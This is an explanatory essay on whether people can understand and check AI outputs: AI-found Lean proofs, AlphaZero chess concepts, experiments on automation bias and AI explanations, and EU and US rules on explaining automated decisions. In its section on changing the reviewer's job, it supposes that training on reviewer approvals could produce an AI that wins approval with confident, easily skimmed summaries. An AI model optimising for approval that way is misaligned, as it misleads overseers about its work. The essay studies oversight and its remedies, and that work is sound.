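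A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass the check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never claimed it did). One of these papers announces a full proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

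Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously enormous theorem, the statement's meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

Mathematicians may learn nothing even from a correct proof of the right statement. In August 2026 Claude began writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic. Mathematicians already had a proof from the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to put the theorem into Lean, compiled Claude's code and ran the standard checks. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he concluded that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

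### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the result changes when that bit flips:

influence of bit i = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

On the four ordinary payments, the bank's fraud check is the polynomial x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Changing either location always changes the output by 1, so both influences are 1. Flipping one bit in an average of 100 bits changes the result by only 1/100, so every influence is the square of that, 1/10,000. But for random bits this average stays close to one half, with a variance of 1/400.

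According to the conjecture, the influences can't all be tiny unless the variance is small or the degree is high. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term.) More precisely, at least one bit has an influence of at least (variance/degree)ᶜ, where c is the same for all such polynomials.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input T times before answering a yes-or-no question, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. If the conjecture is true, a classical computer could read the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. This would work for most inputs, so a quantum computer couldn't need exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on most inputs.

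On 6 November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had the complete proof on the third day of a run. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives the result with c = 7. The best earlier bounds for general polynomials were exponential in the degree.

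Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the proof, though a person still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the published conjecture. Aaronson did not yet understand the proof when writing *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), two days after the announcement, but believed it, partly because of the Lean certificate and partly because other experts had gone over it and understood it. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

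### What the experts did with the proof

Those experts were Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, of MIT and Stanford. In August they had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers, so they were unusually well prepared. Physical Superintelligence gave them the proof, and they worked through it with help from Anthropic's public models.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, follow the supplied proof and credit it with all the key ideas, but reorganise it into four main steps and connect each step to earlier research. They also accept a weaker bound to simplify the argument, guaranteeing an influence of about variance⁸/degree¹² instead of the original's roughly variance^(5/2)/degree⁶.

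A certificate for an output is a set of inputs whose values determine it. A fractional certificate, a central idea in this field, instead gives each input a weight. Whenever changing some inputs changes the output, the weights of those inputs must add up to at least the change in the output. In the fraud check, changing either location alone would lift the flag on the Lisbon payment, so each location needs a weight of 1 and the total weight is 2. If the bank used a network that flagged every card abroad and ignored phones, only the card's location would need a weight, and the total would be 1.

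Other researchers had already shown that polynomials of low degree have cheap fractional certificates. The next part of the proof shows that any yes-or-no function with cheap certificates has an influential input:

largest influence ≥ 4 × A₁ × A₀

Here A₁ is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting inputs with output 0 as zero, and A₀ is the same with the outputs reversed. For the network that ignores phones, both averages are 0.5, so the formula gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly the card's influence. The result isn't obvious in general, because different inputs can settle different cases. Much of the proof goes into showing that at least one input still matters often.

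Blanc and colleagues also explain why an older inequality was not enough. The polynomial can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof first turns it into a yes-or-no function by checking whether the value is above a threshold. When the value is 0.01 from the threshold, the certificate's complexity is 100 times as high. Researchers could already derive a bound that depended on the highest certificate complexity, but a few inputs near the threshold would ruin it. The new inequality averages 1/complexity, so those inputs have little effect.

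A reader who follows this can explain why the proof needs an average and what would go wrong without it, which no one could learn from Lean's approval alone. Blanc and colleagues also describe a counterexample to a conjecture on which two other researchers had based an earlier plan for solving the problem.

All this probably took a few weeks at most. Aaronson heard about the proof several weeks before the announcement, referred Physical Superintelligence to the four experts, and linked to their finished exposition on 8 November. The conjecture had been open since 2009, and Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it with some more years of work. So even for experts, understanding the supplied proof was far quicker than finding one.

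### A proof the reviewers don't fully understand

The reviewers of OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang-Mills theory had a much larger task. Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the pure version of the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Five outside physicists reviewed the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

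The proof consists of about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language. The committee members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long version, as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Turturean's paper, by comparison, is about 60 pages long.

The committee instead concentrated on the theorem's statement. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one OpenAI announced. They compared the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang-Mills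 theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof builds.

Lean could not have done this kind of expert review, and the committee did it without working out a million lines of proof itself. The committee can explain what the theorem means and why people should believe it, but it could not yet fully explain to a physicist why the theorem is true.

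The meaning of the proof is also still in dispute. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official description of the Millennium Prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof. Running Lean again won't resolve that argument, because both sides can accept the proof and still disagree about what the prize requires. The post also mentions that, within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents.

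People can also use Lean to work through a proof they only partly understand. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin put the proof into Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) report that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant in a thick jungle.

### Software that users can trust without reading

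In October 2026 Anthropic announced proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, which are reusable pieces of code. Most software users don't want to understand such proofs. Someone who relies on one needs to know which property it establishes and under what conditions, but doesn't have to read it or know how an AI found it.

There may be very little for a person to read. In a smaller example, an AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. The theorem's statement, which de Moura prints, is three lines long. The theorem is that for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back exactly the original.

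That guarantee is much stronger than a thousand successful tests, and a programmer can understand it in a minute. Its limits are just as easy to work out. A compressor that left all data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. The theorem also covers only the Lean version of zlib, not the original C code.

So the programmer can explain why it is safe to store a file with this software, but not why the algorithm works. That may be enough for a user, but perhaps not for someone who has to modify the code later.

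### Chess lessons from inside a network

None of these reviewers needed to look inside the AI. A study of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, did start there. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in the network that top players didn't know, and to teach them to people:

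1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it rejected, and saved the network's activations along each line.
3. They looked for a short list of weights that made the weighted sum of activations higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. (For plans that prevent something, they looked for a lower sum.) They treated each list as a possible concept.
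4. They used example positions for each concept to train a weaker version of the network, and kept only concepts that helped it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of them.
5. They dropped another 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

This method uses the network's moves and also its internals, as did the probes used to decode an Othello board. The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

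Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported percentages and the four puzzles per concept in each phase.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
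|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, from a combined 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52, but the study was very small, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles before and after were different, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

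The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop would then retreat to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, which puts it on the same square without drawing the pawn forward. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, that sacrifice would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever" because it provoked the pawn's advance.

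This is a good reason for the move, and the grandmaster could understand it without having found the move. It is less clear whether it was AlphaZero's reason. The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, not the weights or activations, and they supplied the interpretation themselves. Schut and colleagues add that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. When the researchers strengthened a concept inside the network, AlphaZero did better on puzzles that required it, but the test they reported used strategic themes that chess players already had names for.

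### Why the answer is right and how the AI found it

Turturean describes in general terms how the AI system found its proof. Copies of the model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other copies. A log of that work could show which ideas the system tried and in what order, but not what in the network's calculations led it to propose a particular idea. Aaronson doesn't know how much the company's system contributed compared with the model.

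Studying the proof doesn't show how the AI found it either. In the same month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) derived the result using a 2005 inequality about algorithms that read one input at a time, so someone who knew only that the conjecture was true could not tell which proof the AI had found. A person who has the AI's proof knows a good reason why the theorem is true, but many different searches could have led to that proof.

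A proof is valid however strangely an AI found it, so a mathematician can accept it without understanding that process. But an auditor checking a lender's model for bias needs to know how the model reached its decisions.

The bank's reviewer has no theorem proving that a payment is fraudulent and doesn't have weeks to study each flag. But people can apply what they learn from one answer to later ones. The grandmasters applied AlphaZero's ideas to positions they had not seen, and other researchers can use the new inequality without repeating the work of Blanc and colleagues. A fraud investigator who had never thought to compare card and phone locations could learn to do so by studying the network's flags. The investigator could then explain in a few seconds why the Lisbon payment is suspicious, but still could not tell whether the bank was running the counting network or the comparing one.

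## What experiments show about people reviewing AI outputs

The mathematicians and grandmasters had time to study each answer and good reason to think it was right. Most reviewers have only a few minutes per case, and they know that some answers are wrong but not which ones. Researchers study this situation by giving people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recording which ones they accept.

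### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to listen to 40 heartbeat recordings and classify each as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

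In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's answers to make it fail gradually. Its answers were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first had to classify the recording from scratch and say how confident they were, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about the case before they can accept a machine's answer.

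With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The judge-first group's initial answers, which they gave without help, did not get significantly worse. In the last three blocks, people with the AI caught some of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone, but they did worse than people without it.

Judging first didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the judge-first group got 52% right and the other group got 65%. There were only two possible answers, so the judge-first group ended up with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time. Their initial answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so they had changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

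Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

### Why judging first was not enough

People who judge a case first have an answer of their own, but when the AI disagrees, they still have to decide who is wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time, then in 100 cases there will be

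- 0.96 × 0.25 × 100 = 24 in which the AI is right and the doctor is wrong
- 0.04 × 0.75 × 100 = 3 in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually give way, because the AI is right in 24 of the 27 disagreements. The same calculation gives very different results for the AI's real accuracy in the four blocks:

| AI's real accuracy | Disagreements in ten cases | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
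|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

When the AI disagreed with participants, their best policy changed from deferring to it in the first block to keeping their own answers in the second. They had no correct answers to check against, so they could only notice that the AI was disagreeing with them more often, which might mean that either its answers or their own were getting worse.

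Many of the doctors seem to have blamed themselves. Those in the judge-first group became less confident in their initial answers over the four blocks, although those answers stayed about as accurate. This confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI had clearly dropped only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

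Relying on reviewers as a safeguard is a problem even if we accept that they must reason from scratch, because they can reach the right answer that way and then abandon it.

The study has several limits. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Real systems may fail more slowly or intermittently. Every participant had the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, though experience didn't change the findings. The two groups differed most in the last block, where the AI's total failure coincided with the mismatched pictures, so the study can't separate their effects.

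The study is also too small to show that judging first does harm. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks. But based on a simple comparison of the reported averages and spreads, a gap as large as the one in the last block would occur about 9% of the time even if judging first made no difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites more encouraging earlier studies, in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort. So judging first may help in some tasks, but an organisation can't assume it will work.

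### A hundred experiments on people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of the team − average of the comparison) / typical spread of the scores

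If the scores in an experiment typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored about 2.3 points lower.

On average, the human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The teams therefore did not achieve complementary performance.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team tended to beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

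| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The heart sounds are an exception, because in the last three blocks people were better than the AI and it still made them worse. This is probably because participants had been told to expect 96% accuracy from the AI, so even those who were good at judging heart sounds had bad information about it.

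The type of task also mattered. Teams lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most reviewers do. They did better at creating content such as text or images, though that gain (g = 0.19) could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance, and their results were promising but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

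Explanations made no significant difference to how well the teams did. Nor did showing the AI's confidence.

### Explanations of a biased model

An average over many experiments could hide cases where explanations are especially useful, such as when an explanation reveals a fault in the AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested such a case. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. About half saw the AI's predictions with explanations based on the patient's images, and the rest saw only the predictions.

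A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers used a systematically biased model instead, and that the explanations did not reverse the loss. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did reveal the fault, showing that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

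In the husky experiment, by contrast, most of the students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it after LIME highlighted the snow. But those students were judging a classifier, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose patients, which takes more than knowing that the model's reason is bad.

Explanations often add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The review reports that they were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

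In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four explanation layouts, including tables and decision trees, on 22 general practitioners. The layout changed how long the doctors took and how much they trusted the AI, but not how accurate they were. However, the doctors were right more than 95% of the time on average, so their accuracy had little room to improve.

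### Explanations that make people agree

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people online to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a language model's prediction. Some also saw an explanation that the researchers had prompted the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

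None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but people followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

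Mishra and colleagues looked more closely at how explanations can improve accuracy without helping people find mistakes. They asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice on each car and was right about three quarters of them. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

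Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% for people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% for people who also saw the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues call this a gain in "appropriate reliance", meaning that people more often accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. But nearly all of the gain came from accepting right advice, which people did 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

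A simple formula shows why this distinction matters. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject. With only two possible answers,

share of correct decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·r

People who saw only the overall advice had a = 0.678 and r = 0.438. People who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments had a = 0.774 and r = 0.354. The first row of this table gives the measured results, and the other two show what would happen if people behaved in the same way with a worse AI:

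| AI's accuracy | Advice only | Advice, explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The extra material helps when the AI is good and does harm when the AI is bad, which is when a reviewer matters most. Most participants in the heart-sound study didn't notice that their AI had got worse, so people may not become more careful with a worse AI.

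In the car study, someone who accepted all the AI's advice without reading anything would have been right 75% of the time, higher than the average accuracy in any group. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and in about two thirds of those cases the advice was right.

The separate assessments had an especially worrying effect when the photographs and the specifications led to the same conclusion. Showing people this agreement raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same language model, so they could share mistakes, but people seem to have treated them as independent evidence. Showing people that the assessments disagreed changed almost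 nothing.

### Where explanations helped

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right AI advice and rejected wrong advice. Explanations and other aids helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest cases of explanations helping people review AI outputs. In the experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with a language model's answers in front of them. Students who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, better than the model's own 60%.

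These explanations raised the share of the model's right answers that students accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised the share of wrong answers that students corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, which still left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether students did better with the model than they would have done alone.

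On visual puzzles, where people work out which shape completes a pattern, Cohen and colleagues found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer did not make people more accurate. A group of 27 students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. In a second experiment with 100 students, explanations, heatmaps and probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the answer alone.

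One possible reason is that a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a written description of shapes back into a picture. Written directions through a maze were unhelpful for a similar reason. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. But the two sets of experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation, so the match between words and task may not be the whole reason.

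Doctors have benefited from explanations too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a standard answer with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not clearly improve accuracy.

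It isn't certain that the explanations deserve all the credit. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it gave a standard answer, so the first group had slightly better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step version. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. (This also removed many of the cases in which advice could make the most difference.)

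Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists find errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers and 30.6% of the standard ones. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the wrong top suggestion 80% of the time.

Some experiments were designed in a way that made a positive result almost certain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so a participant who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* is more informative. It reports that in some tasks where the person and the AI would each have been wrong alone, seeing the AI's explanation helped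 people think their way to the right answer, even though the explanation's conclusion was false.

### Finding out who was right

Most experiments never tell participants whether they were right, which makes it hard for them to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report that only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

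In experiments with explanations but no feedback, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In experiments with both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though this average comes from only 24 results and is uncertain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers interpret this to mean that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

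The pattern is plausible, but none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments may have caused it. The study by Marusich and colleagues is some evidence against it. Participants learned the correct answer after every prediction, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy. But they made only 20 predictions each after a short practice, which may be too few to learn from.

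Many real reviewers would struggle to get this feedback. The bank can learn from a phone call whether the Lisbon payment was genuine, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Why people accept wrong answers

This problem is usually called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. According to the report, the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

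This is a useful label for what people do, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers have proposed several causes, which call for different remedies.

People may follow a machine's answer because it saves them the effort of looking for evidence themselves. They may also be anchored by it, meaning that the first answer they see pulls their own judgement towards it. Judging first should help with both, because people have to examine the case and commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. It didn't help in the heart-sound study, so neither cause can fully explain those results. Both may still matter a great deal for reviewers who see the AI's answer first and have a long queue.

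The results fit better with a third cause, people's doubt about their own judgement. Cohen and colleagues found more evidence for this in the visual puzzles. When students' first answers differed from the AI's, those with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence switched 36% of the time. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right. But this was an exploratory analysis of 27 students, and the researchers didn't manipulate confidence, so it can't prove that doubt caused the switching.

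If doubt is the main problem, reviewers need accurate information about how reliable the AI currently is and how reliable they are themselves. Asking them to think harder won't solve it.

Loss of skill happens more slowly. People who rarely do a task may become worse at it, and then can't recognise a machine's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over. Skill loss can't explain the heart-sound results, because the participants' unassisted accuracy held steady over the short experiment. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors performing colonoscopies that points to a risk of losing skills after using AI. The study was observational, so other causes are hard to rule out.

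### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because reviewers get tired of approving things, stop reading closely and gradually lose their skills. If developers then use those approvals to train the next version, they may produce an AI that is better at getting approval, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

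Some proposed remedies make approval harder, such as requiring reviewers to record their own view first or asking them what evidence would change their minds. Others protect attention and skill through breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Organisations could also reserve human approval for decisions that need it, let machines check whatever doesn't require judgement, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. The reviewer should not benefit when the output is approved.

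The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. The heart-sound study directly tested one, recording a view first, though with single classifications rather than the long tasks of AI agents. Its results suggest that the recorded view may be more useful to the organisation than to the reviewer. In the later blocks, participants' initial answers were more accurate than their final ones. A hospital that stored both answers could also have noticed that disagreements with the AI were becoming more common, and investigated. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help doctors keep their skills, although it takes longer.

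Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If someone's reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, that person may have stopped paying attention. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

A related proposal is to plant cases with known answers, called canaries. A known error in the AI's output tests whether the reviewer catches it, and a task with a known result tests the AI. A system that is really 96% accurate would get four or more out of ten heart sound recordings wrong only about once in 2,300 tries, so testing the AI on ten recordings with known results would probably have exposed the problem in the second block, when most of the doctors hadn't noticed anything.

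The known cases have to resemble those the AI currently handles. If they do, the bank could run its fraud check every morning on recent payments that customers have already confirmed or disputed, and tell its reviewers how many the network got wrong.

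## What laws require to be explained, and whether people meet the same standard

Daily tests can tell a bank how often its network is wrong, but a customer whose application the bank has refused wants to know about one decision. Laws in the European Union and the United States give such customers a right to some kind of explanation. "Why?" can be a question about the process behind an output, its justification or its correctness, and the main rules differ in which of these they cover:

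| Rule | Who must do what | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | whoever makes an automated decision must explain it to the person affected | process, so that the person can dispute whether the decision is correct |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | a system's developer must build it so that people can oversee it | correctness |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation using the system must explain its decision to the person affected | process, including any part that people played |
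| US Regulation B | a lender must give a refused applicant its specific reasons | process |

A reviewer can most easily supply a justification, which is not the main subject of any of these rules.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

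A company might try to avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

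The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that when a score plays "a determining role" in lending, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one, because a lender generally doesn't have the information. As in step 3 of the argument, a bank employee who signs such a refusal sees the score but cannot tell how it was calculated.

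The ruling doesn't specify what share of refusals is too high. It also concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle the case where an employee approves the output of the bank's own model. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 do cover that case. Under them, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

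A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a review was a token gesture. If a model is right about 97 of 100 refusals, a perfect reviewer upholds 97, only three fewer than a reviewer who confirms everything. A regulator could learn more from how long the reviews took, what the reviewer could see besides the score, and what happened to the three wrong refusals. The experiments on reviewers suggest that even a conscientious reviewer might miss those three, so a review can satisfy the guidelines without catching the model's mistakes.

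German law required anyone using a score to be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data behind it were relevant to the prediction. This justifies the choice of data in general, but not the refusal of a particular applicant. The German court also seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good.

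An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what the company should disclose, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must provide this explanation even when the calculation is complex.

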